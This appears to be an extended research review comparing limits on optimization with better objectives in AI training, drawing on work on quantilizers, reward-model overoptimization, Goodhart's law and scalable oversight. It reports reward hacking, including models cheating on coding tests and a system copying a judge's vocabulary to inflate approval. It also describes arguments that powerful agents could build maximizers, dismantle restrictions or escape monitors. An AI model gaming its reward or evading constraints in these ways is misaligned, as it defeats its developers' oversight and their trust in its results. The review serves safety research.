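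Taylor replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If that plan has a one-in-a-million chance under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This works only if the plan is rare under γ. Engineers regularly hand problems to optimization software, and Yudkowsky observes that a sufficiently intelligent person might eventually build an AI to save effort. A γ based on such people could make delegation fairly common. Gillen accepts that quantilizers may build maximizers and suggests adding a penalty for plans that gain much more power than expected.

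Giving an aspiration an upper limit removes one reason for an agent to delegate to a maximizer, since overshooting also misses the target. Critics respond that an agent with a modest goal might still take extreme measures to make sure it succeeds. SatisfIA's users can guard against this by including the probability of success in the aspiration and setting it below 100%, so that the agent gains nothing from extra certainty. But the project has excluded, for now, the problem of agents that cause others to maximize.

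### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The quantilizer multiplies any risk already in γ. If one trusted action in a thousand is catastrophic, a q of 0.01 allows a 10% risk of catastrophe. Small risks are also hard to verify. Developers would need about three million trials without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million is catastrophic.

Supporters reply that γ only has to be safe on average. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. Gillen would use a model that imitates people, or restrict γ to behaviour whose results people can evaluate. Ordinary human behaviour at least has a long record, unlike a maximizer's novel plans.

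That record may be less reassuring than it looks because, according to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. For example, setting off a minute later can prevent one traffic accident and cause another. For a person who cannot foresee either, the two possibilities roughly cancel out. An agent that can foresee such effects but ranks actions by a flawed proxy might choose actions that do the harm without the good that used to balance it. If an agent is free to do anything, the hidden effects of its actions could be very good or very bad, and then only plain imitation of γ is safe. Quantilizers are therefore easier to defend for limited tasks, where much less is at stake in each action.

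### Limits over many steps

A limit on single actions weakens over a sequence of actions. With q = 0.1, each action can be up to ten times as likely as under γ. Over six steps, these factors can multiply to a million, so a sequence that γ would produce once in a million attempts could happen every time.

In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the two are equally likely under γ. Another computer records each decision as a zero or a one and, after a million decisions, runs the record as a program. Each decision is at most twice as likely as under γ, but together they could form the code of a dangerous AI.

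One solution is to quantilize whole policies. The agent ranks complete plans and picks at random from the top tenth. Expected harm then stays within ten times that of γ, however long the plan is. But this single factor of ten covers all the steps together. Split equally among six steps, it comes to a factor of about 1.5 each, which is like discarding only the worst third of the options every time. Over 1,000 steps, the agent would behave almost exactly like γ.

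Ranking whole policies is also impractical in complex environments, because their number grows exponentially with the number of possible situations. Gillen proposes building the plan piece by piece instead, choosing each piece with the probability it would have in a quantilized whole plan, given the pieces before it. This keeps the overall bound. However, calculating those probabilities requires considering all the ways the plan could continue, which may be nearly as hard as ranking complete plans.

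The limits do not compound if the decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each one. In that case, an agent that quantilizes every decision with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much total harm as γ would. Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2018 that, under an assumption of this kind, planning for a limited agent is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The trading program violates the assumption because no single trade does any harm. Taylor suspected that such cases are unusual and that limiting each decision separately is normally safe, but had no precise condition for telling the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

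### What these researchers want to do next

Finding that condition is one of the open problems. Yudkowsky's priority is ensuring that a mild optimizer does not build or become a strong one, and he wants a setting for mildness that stays fixed as the agent changes. He expects progress mainly from theory about agents with unlimited computing power, because the problem is hard to reproduce in current machine learning systems or toy examples. That judgement may be out of date, since AI agents can now write optimization software and start other agents.

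Everitt and colleagues ask whether a quantilizer would have a stronger guarantee if it could learn about its reward from more than one source. Gillen wants to train planners that optimize softly and later use them to assist alignment research. There is already a training objective whose best solution is close to a quantilizer, but using it with language models would require a fast way to calculate how much to favour each plan. Heitzig's group plans to develop versions that learn from experience, test them in driving simulators, and study how they behave alongside agents that maximize.

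Much of this work needs mathematics more than computing power, which is one reason to think that a few people could make progress. *When to use quantilization* ranks the quantilizer among the best innovations in AI safety and suggests that researchers have neglected it partly because they are unsure which formal problem it solves, the kind of question a single good paper could settle. Gillen developed the reliability-based limit in a mentoring programme for new researchers, and only learned just before publishing that Taylor had proved something very similar eight years earlier. SatisfIA had about a dozen people working a few hours a week in the spring of 2024, and by August four of them had published an algorithm with proofs and code.

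Progress on working systems has been slower. Gillen had tested the reliability-based limit only on artificial examples. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) describes a two-month internship under Heitzig in which the intern tried to train aspiration-based agents instead of programming them. The method showed promise when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with uncertain payoffs, but it fell short in more complex environments.

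## The case for doing both, and when one kind of work replaces the other

Wang and colleagues favour both limiting optimization and improving the objective because of how they explain reward hacking. They argue that a reward compresses many human aims into one number, and optimization then amplifies the effects of whatever that number leaves out. The system and its judge may also adapt to each other without fixing the errors they share. The remedies they review are more detailed rewards, less optimization pressure, and judges that developers keep updating during training.

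The combination they explicitly recommend is narrower. It pairs limits on drift from the reference policy with "reshaped" rewards, on the ground that neither is enough alone. A reshaped reward levels off at high values, so a response that already scores well gains little by scoring higher, but the reward is no more accurate than before. Strictly, then, they recommend using two kinds of limit together. Whether limits should also be combined with better objectives depends on how the two interact, and most of the evidence on that traces back to one experiment.

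### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality changes with optimization pressure. Human ratings would have cost too much for the many measurements this required, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score the responses.

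They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both ways, the gold score first rose and then fell as the researchers optimized harder against the proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

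best-of-n:  R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial model. The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the two constants reflect different faults in the proxy. Random noise wastes part of the optimization on responses that scored well by luck. This lowers a, but quality keeps rising under simple assumptions about the noise. The fall in quality comes mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. These errors show up in b, and they are the ones a limit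 protects against.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More preference data also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy any sooner. However, the researchers compared only those two sizes.

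Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a penalty, training reached a higher proxy score at any given distance from the initial model, but the gold score depended only on the distance. The penalty made training settle closer to the initial model, much as stopping early would have. If this holds in general, a KL penalty can limit how far training moves from the initial model but cannot raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

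Because the gold model stands in for human raters, the experiment cannot capture cases in which raters themselves prefer responses that only look good. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers advise caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that can do this.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with other, openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) did the same. Coste and colleagues also mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to make the setting more realistic, since human raters often disagree at about that rate.

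They then changed the reward and the limit together. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points and combined the scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest of the five or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n sampling, the cautious scores removed the decline entirely, up to 12,500 samples. Under reinforcement learning they only reduced it, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. This is the most direct experimental support for doing both, because a much gentler limit was enough once the reward was better. The models were small, though, with only 1.4 billion parameters in the policy.

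Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The highest true reward that a developer can reach grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the KL budget. Their reasoning treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing among e^K draws. But a developer can select well only among responses that the data cover, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The smaller of the two allowances sets the ceiling, so the KL budget should grow with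 the logarithm of M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The predicted curve explained about 95 to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse. The theory assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about responses outside the data. Real reward models do generalize, yet the rule still held on prompts outside their training data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by actually training the policy.

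Under this rule, doubling the safe KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make harder optimization safe. The rule does not cover how much a developer would gain from better judges.

The curve is less universal than these experiments suggest. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds on proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and true reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting more strongly on it does no harm. With other proxies, quality declines from the first step of optimization, so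 it is best not to optimize them at all, and only a better proxy helps.

Wahi also questions whether distance from the initial model is a good measure of danger. A large change may stay where the proxy is accurate, while a small one can increase the use of an exploit that the initial model already used occasionally. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A limit on distance is therefore useful only to the extent that distance predicts error in the particular case.

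### When a better objective replaces a limit

When quality rises and then falls, the simple best-of-n curve can show how the two kinds of work interact. Take R(d) = d(a − b·d), with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where R is 1. By d = 6, R has fallen to −3, far below the initial model's 0.

Now suppose researchers improve the reward enough to halve b. The peak moves out to d = 4 and rises to 2, and R at d = 6 becomes 1.5. Before the improvement, a developer gained 4 points by stopping at the peak instead of continuing to d = 6. Now the gain is only 0.5. But if the pressure rises to d = 10, R drops to −2.5 even with the better reward, and stopping at the peak gains 4.5 points.

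| What the developer does | R when pressure would reach 6 | R when pressure would reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −15 |
| Stops at the peak, old reward | 1 | 1 |
| Halves b, no stop | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Halves b and stops at the new peak | 2 | 2 |

At d = 6, taking either measure removes most of the benefit of adding the other. A developer who has already halved b gains little from a perfect stop, and one who already stops perfectly gains 1 point from halving b instead of 4.5. If the developer can take only one measure, the better objective gives the higher result at this pressure. Beyond about d = 6.8 the stop is better, because its result stays at 1 while the result of the better objective keeps falling. In general, overshooting the peak lowers the result by b times the square of the overshoot, so any b above zero does severe harm at a high enough pressure.

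Best-of-n sampling could not reach these pressures in practice, since d = 6 would take about 10^16 samples. Reinforcement learning can reach them, and its curve bends more gently, which favours improving the objective. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning formula, quality peaks at about d = 2.7. Halving b moves the peak to about d = 20. Stopping at d = 6 would then gain nothing, because quality would still be rising. Pressure would have to reach about d = 32 before a perfect stop gained as much as it did at d = 6 under the old reward. So a better objective can replace a limit up to much higher pressures than the simpler curve implies, but not indefinitely.

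The answer therefore depends on whether pressure stays fixed. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for twice as long about doubled the pressure. A better reward also gives developers a reason to train for longer, because the peak is further away. On the best-of-n curve, b must halve each time pressure doubles for the peak to keep up. Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, and by the rule of Aouad and colleagues, a developer who relied on preference data alone would then need the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, so a thousand would become a trillion. A better objective can largely replace a limit at fixed pressure, but when pressure keeps growing it can do so only if the reward improves just as steadily, which more data of the same kind will not achieve.

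Developers might be able to optimize further if they collect fresh data as the policy changes. They can optimize for a short distance, gather new comparisons on the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated the gain from this approach, assuming that each round follows the same curve and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, three rounds of d = 2 in the example above would each add 1 point. The policy would end at a total distance of 6 with R = 3, whereas a single run of that distance against a fixed reward would end at R = −3. That result is better than any row of the table, and it requires both limiting optimization in each round and improving the reward model before the next.

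The assumptions are optimistic, because later rounds may bring smaller gains and the researchers expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. The new judgments also have to come from outside the loop. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that learn mainly from each other can settle on shared shortcuts, and they cite work in which a model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge.

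### How a limit can be a claim about the reward

So far the two families have looked like separate tools, but mathematically they overlap. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximizing a reward with a KL penalty is the same as maximizing a worst-case reward with no penalty. In the notation of the training formula, for a single prompt:

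max over π of { E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) }  =  max over π of min over Δ of E[ r(y) − Δ(y) ]

Δ(y) is an amount that an imagined opponent subtracts from the reward of response y after seeing the policy. The opponent has to respect a budget:

Σ π_ref(y) · e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

Because the budget weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, the opponent can subtract far more reward from rare responses than from common ones. With β = 1, it can subtract at most 0.7 points from a response that the reference policy writes half the time, but up to 13.8 points from one that it writes once in a million. Doubling β doubles both limits. A developer who adds a KL penalty therefore acts as if the reward could be badly wrong about unusual responses and only slightly wrong about familiar ones. In return, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the penalized objective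 if the true reward is any of those the opponent could have produced.

Karwowski and colleagues prove a similar result for another set of possible errors. They measure the gap between two rewards as an angle, which is zero when both rank all policies the same way. Choosing the policy that does best under the worst-case reward within a given angle of the proxy is the same as maximizing the proxy minus a penalty that grows with the angle.

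Many limits can be interpreted this way, so it helps to ask which errors a developer should prepare for. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide because it makes training too cautious about some good policies and not cautious enough about some bad ones. They make the reward model cautious instead. Their method repeatedly picks the responses that the reward model scores highest and trains it to score them lower relative to responses from a reference policy, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in its data. This tends to remove high scores that the preference data do not support.

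On a post-summarization task, best-of-n sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty, and it performed well despite moving far from the original data. Here work on the reward replaced a limit, though not completely. Their theoretical guarantee applies only to comparisons with policies that the preference data cover, and the training algorithm, PPO, also restricts how far each update can move the policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this built-in restriction seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit KL penalty did, and could not explain why.

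*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work, including the reports on the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leaves out the KL penalty. Leaving it out does not show that a developer has stopped limiting optimization.

Other methods are just as hard to classify. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier regularization method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that a penalty that had already worked in practice amounts to pessimism about the features of a response where the reward is most uncertain. Either method could be classified as limiting optimization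 or as improving the objective, and the number of researchers counted in each group would depend on that classification.

The two kinds of work overlap but are not interchangeable. Developers can use the mathematics to derive a limit from a belief about the reward's errors, but they need another source for that belief. The guarantee no longer applies if the true reward lies outside the set the developer prepared for. Finding out where rewards go wrong is empirical work on objectives, and developers could use its results to choose a limit.

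### Whether joint work deserves its own share

Every comparison in the worked example depends on the developer knowing where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had a gold model, but developers of real systems have none. If b is really 0.25, a developer who believes it is 0.125 will be too confident and stop at d = 4, where R is zero and training has achieved nothing. One who believes b is 0.5 will be too cautious and stop at d = 1, where R is 0.75, a quarter less than the possible gain.

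The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues propose has the same weakness. It halts training once further gains in proxy reward become too small, relative to how much the policy is changing, to guarantee a gain in true reward. To apply it, a developer needs an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward. With a correct bound, the rule prevented every decline in true reward in their experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the bound is too small, the policy may end up as bad as it would have without the rule. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward, so improving the objective also reduces how much reward the rule gives up. Gillen's cap on optimization likewise depends on an accurate estimate of the proxy's error.

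Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments. Having experts score every response in training would cost too much, but choosing among ten saved versions of a model takes far fewer judgments. In the compiler task that Zhao and colleagues studied, the hidden tests could have served the same purpose by showing that the genuine compiler was better than the lookup table. Developers have to keep such a measure out of training, and they cannot reuse the same hidden tests forever, because even choosing among saved versions optimizes slightly against them.

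This work overlaps with improving the objective, because amplified oversight aims at the same judgments that an expert check would need. One could object that a separate budget might only divide the same researchers under a new name, but the two jobs need different measurements. Setting a limit requires knowing how large a judge's remaining error is and how fast it grows as the policy moves away from familiar behaviour. Researchers improving a judge want to know whether it is more accurate than the last one, and they can establish that without learning either of those things.

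Experiments that vary the reward and the limit together, and check the results against an independent measure, answer both questions at once. Coste and colleagues found in one such experiment with small models that a better reward could cut the necessary penalty by a factor of twenty, which separate studies of rewards and penalties would have missed. Similar experiments that use human experts in place of a gold model, and train policies for much longer, deserve some dedicated effort, especially for tasks such as programming, where thorough checks take a lot of work but are possible. Tasks that nobody can yet judge reliably have no independent measure, so research on oversight has to come first.

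## Whether a good enough objective can be built

How much effort researchers should put into improving objectives depends partly on how good an objective can get. They might build one that stays safe however hard a system pursues it, or one that is safe up to a level of optimization pressure known in advance. It might also turn out that every proxy they can write breaks down at a point nobody can predict.

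If an objective could be made safe under any amount of optimization pressure, almost everyone should work on it, with limits as a stopgap until it is ready. If an objective could be made safe only up to a known pressure, some researchers should try to raise that level and others should measure it, while limits keep systems below it. Gillen's cap on optimization fits this case, because designers calculate it from the proxy's measured reliability. If neither kind of objective is possible, work on objectives may still produce better products, but it cannot make strong optimization safe. Effort should then go to methods that do not require knowing how reliable the proxy is, such as imitating people or quantilizing over a trusted distribution of actions.

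### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

The model that Neth examines, in which a robot sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out, comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four values can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible result is 5 on each, a total of 20. Diversity is hard to measure and well-being very hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with 2 on each of those and 6 on each of the others, a total of 16. The total can rise toward 20 while the four values even out. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1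 and the other two fall to zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, however bad an outcome one names, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually leads to a worse one, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

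Neth objects to both conditions. Omitted attributes may have a floor that stops the damage early, and the assumption about pushing the world too far excludes any values that limit how bad things can get. Neth avoids both problems by requiring instead that some omitted feature be above its minimum today, and that every achievable world in which it is at its minimum be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then end in a world worse than today's. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications may end up with papers of no significance, and no number of papers would make up for that loss.

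These results show that an objective that omits something important cannot be safe at every level of optimization pressure. They have weaker implications for an objective that responds to everything people care about but gives some of it the wrong weight. A language model acting as a judge may be closer to this second kind, since it can respond to anything a text describes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm from an incomplete proxy can be avoided. One way is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that each gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Another is for people to replace the proxy as the world changes. Replacing the proxy fails if the robot may sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, in which case people do best to switch it off at once. The method works if the robot wastes no resources, the proxy always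 includes the attributes where improvement currently matters most, and the robot moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two methods leads to the best achievable world.

The first remedy limits what the robot may change, and updating the proxy also requires limiting the robot's speed, so the theory favours both limiting optimization and improving the objective. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

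### Why almost every proxy ranks some behaviour wrongly

A proxy can also fail by scoring one policy above another when the true reward does the opposite. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy hackable. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms to clean, because a set with a higher reward never has fewer rooms than a set with a lower one.

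The two-room reward fails once the robot can randomize. It could clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days, for an average of 1.5 clean rooms and a reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic every day gives one clean room but a reward of 1, so the worse plan scores higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Policies that choose once, at random, between the best behaviour and the worst show why. The true reward might rate some other policy as highly as a 60% chance of the best behaviour, while the proxy rates it as highly as an 80% chance. A policy with a 70% chance of the best behaviour is then better than that other policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy.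 To rule out every such conflict, the two rewards must give the same percentage for every policy, which means they rank all policies identically.

For any finite list of policies, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a technical condition on how the policies differ in the situations they visit. The guarantee is modest because the proof adjusts the true reward until two policies tie, so the proxy may differ only in giving those two the same score. The guarantee does not extend to considering only policies that already score well, or to requiring the robot to act almost predictably, because both leave a continuous range of policies. Language models in training are closer to the robot that may randomize, since training can make any response slightly more or less likely.

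*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to an agent's learned model of how the world responds to its actions, but it gives no matching guarantee for finite lists in that setting. An agent that plans with such a model could go wrong even if its objective were perfect.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the possible policies, control optimization, or stop relying on reward maximization. They also concede that their definition of a hackable proxy is arguably too strict, since it includes any proxy that misorders a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive, because only a rescaled copy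 of the true reward can meet it.

A more practical standard covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the one that maximizes it and a reference policy. If the maximizing policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy, it scores at least as high on the true reward. A developer would need to know only this for that one training run, although the proxy might still misorder many other policies.

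### Errors that survive strong selection

An imperfect objective could still be safe under strong optimization if its largest errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, half of the top-scoring response's lead over the mean score then comes from higher quality, whether it beat a hundred others or a million, so more selection keeps improving quality. If the errors are occasionally enormous, the top response out of a million will probably be the one with the largest error, and its quality will be close to average, so moderate selection would have found a better response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang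 distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

This is the best theoretical reason to hope for an objective that is safe however strongly it is optimized, since it allows the objective to contain errors. But nobody can confirm it by testing ordinary behaviour, because the errors that matter are rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats limited training data as a second source of misspecification, besides the choice of measure, because the data determine the objective only for the inputs they cover.

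A small error in the objective can also do severe damage if the system can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, and the proxy mistakenly adds a twentieth of that reward for an intermediate step. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to an ordinary state, and it takes a long time to return. If returning takes 1,000 moves, pursuing the goal earns about a thousandth of the large reward per move, while waiting at the intermediate step earns a twentieth. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore never goes on to the goal. The proxy is correct everywhere else, so a test of its average accuracy could easily miss the problem.

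### Whether every flaw becomes dangerous

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine an extreme version of Goodhart's law, on which pursuing virtually any goal far enough would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument they analyse has four steps:

1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
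2. A misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restricting the agent's actions will not prevent this if the agent is powerful enough, because it can work through other people, build successors, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

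The conclusion only concerns what happens in the limit. Each objective could have its own dangerous level of optimization, and all those levels could be far beyond what anyone will reach. The conclusion therefore allows for an objective that is safe up to a known level of optimization. It would be much worse if a single reachable level were dangerous for every objective. Dividing research effort requires knowing how far a better objective raises the dangerous level, a question that Kovarik and colleagues set aside.

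Kovarik and colleagues doubt that theory can easily settle even the weaker claim. A useful model would need a world where people can die out and an agent can dismantle almost anything, including the restrictions on itself. Human concepts could not be built in as basic parts, because we learn nothing about misspecification by watching an agent choose between actions labelled "help" and "harm". Experts would also have to work out the agent's near-optimal strategy, which they can do for some variants of poker but not for anything like the real world. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods cannot detect the danger, if it is real.

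The fourth step also counts against placing external constraints on an agent that is optimizing as hard as it can, but it counts much less against designing the agent to optimize less.

### What language models know about human values

Language models are a reason to doubt the first step of that argument. A designer can now describe a situation to a model, ask whether the people in it would be happy, and usually get a sensible answer, without having to define happiness in terms of physics. OpenAI's Model Spec relies on this ability by stating goals in ordinary language. On this view, models already contain the concepts an objective needs, and the remaining task is to use them in training.

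The usual reply is that understanding values differs from scoring them robustly. A judge that answers most ordinary questions well can still make mistakes on unusual responses, and training steers the policy toward the ones the judge overrates. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a judge that ranks responses well may be a poor training signal. However many human comparisons a developer collects, many reward functions will fit them. Training also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. With β at 1 in the training formula, widening a response's lead over a rival from one point to five makes it about 55 times more likely relative to that rival, although the ranking stays the same. The paper cites a comparison in which the reward model with the best score on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, produced the weakest policy.

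A model can also learn to cheat even after it has been taught good values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied character training, which aims to instil a described set of rules or values, to the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and evaluated it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, even in a version that grounded the rules in values.

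The original argument still has some force despite these replies. Good concepts should make it easier to build a judge, and better judges do allow more optimization. But neither point gives us reason to expect a judge whose errors stay harmless however strong the optimization pressure is.

### Removing one error can strengthen another

Developers usually improve a reward model by finding a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and correcting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested what then happens to the optimization pressure that had been exploiting the bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a larger reward model for 600 steps. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token, a short unit of text. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

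| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have counted the correction as a success. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which shows that the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that hedging takes up words and reward models score confident answers higher, so a model penalized for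 length drops the hedges.

The experiment used one small model and a blunt penalty, and some of the lost accuracy may reflect answers that were too short. But the same researchers found a similar problem with a published correction that statistically removes the link between reward and length. On one benchmark, the average strength of that link across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original.

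Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect such failures, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. They construct four cases that look identical on any such test and differ only in the starting model. After training, the correction works cleanly in the first case. In the second, it improves quality but shifts another bias. In the third, it trades one bias for another without a gain, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and lowers quality.

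Telling these cases apart requires training a policy or selecting responses with the reward before and after the correction, then comparing true quality and several other biases in the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, starting from at least two different models. They reviewed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these only the new tests showed the drop. Twelve reported better quality without tracking the necessary biases, and 13 did not measure the quality of the trained policy.

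So corrections to an objective can work, but developers have rarely run tests that would show whether they do. Even the recommended test covers only the biases someone thought to include. This is a reason to aim for an objective that is safe up to a tested level of optimization pressure, rather than one that is safe at any level.

### Oversight of stronger systems

An objective also has to keep working as the system it trains becomes more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about 10 games in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots, and separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary in four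 games.

In one game, the overseer judges a debate over two possible answers. In another, Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the third, the overseer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program, and in the fourth, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping. Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which checked a stronger one still, and so on. For each game, they used the number of steps that worked best.

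| Game | Estimated success across a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
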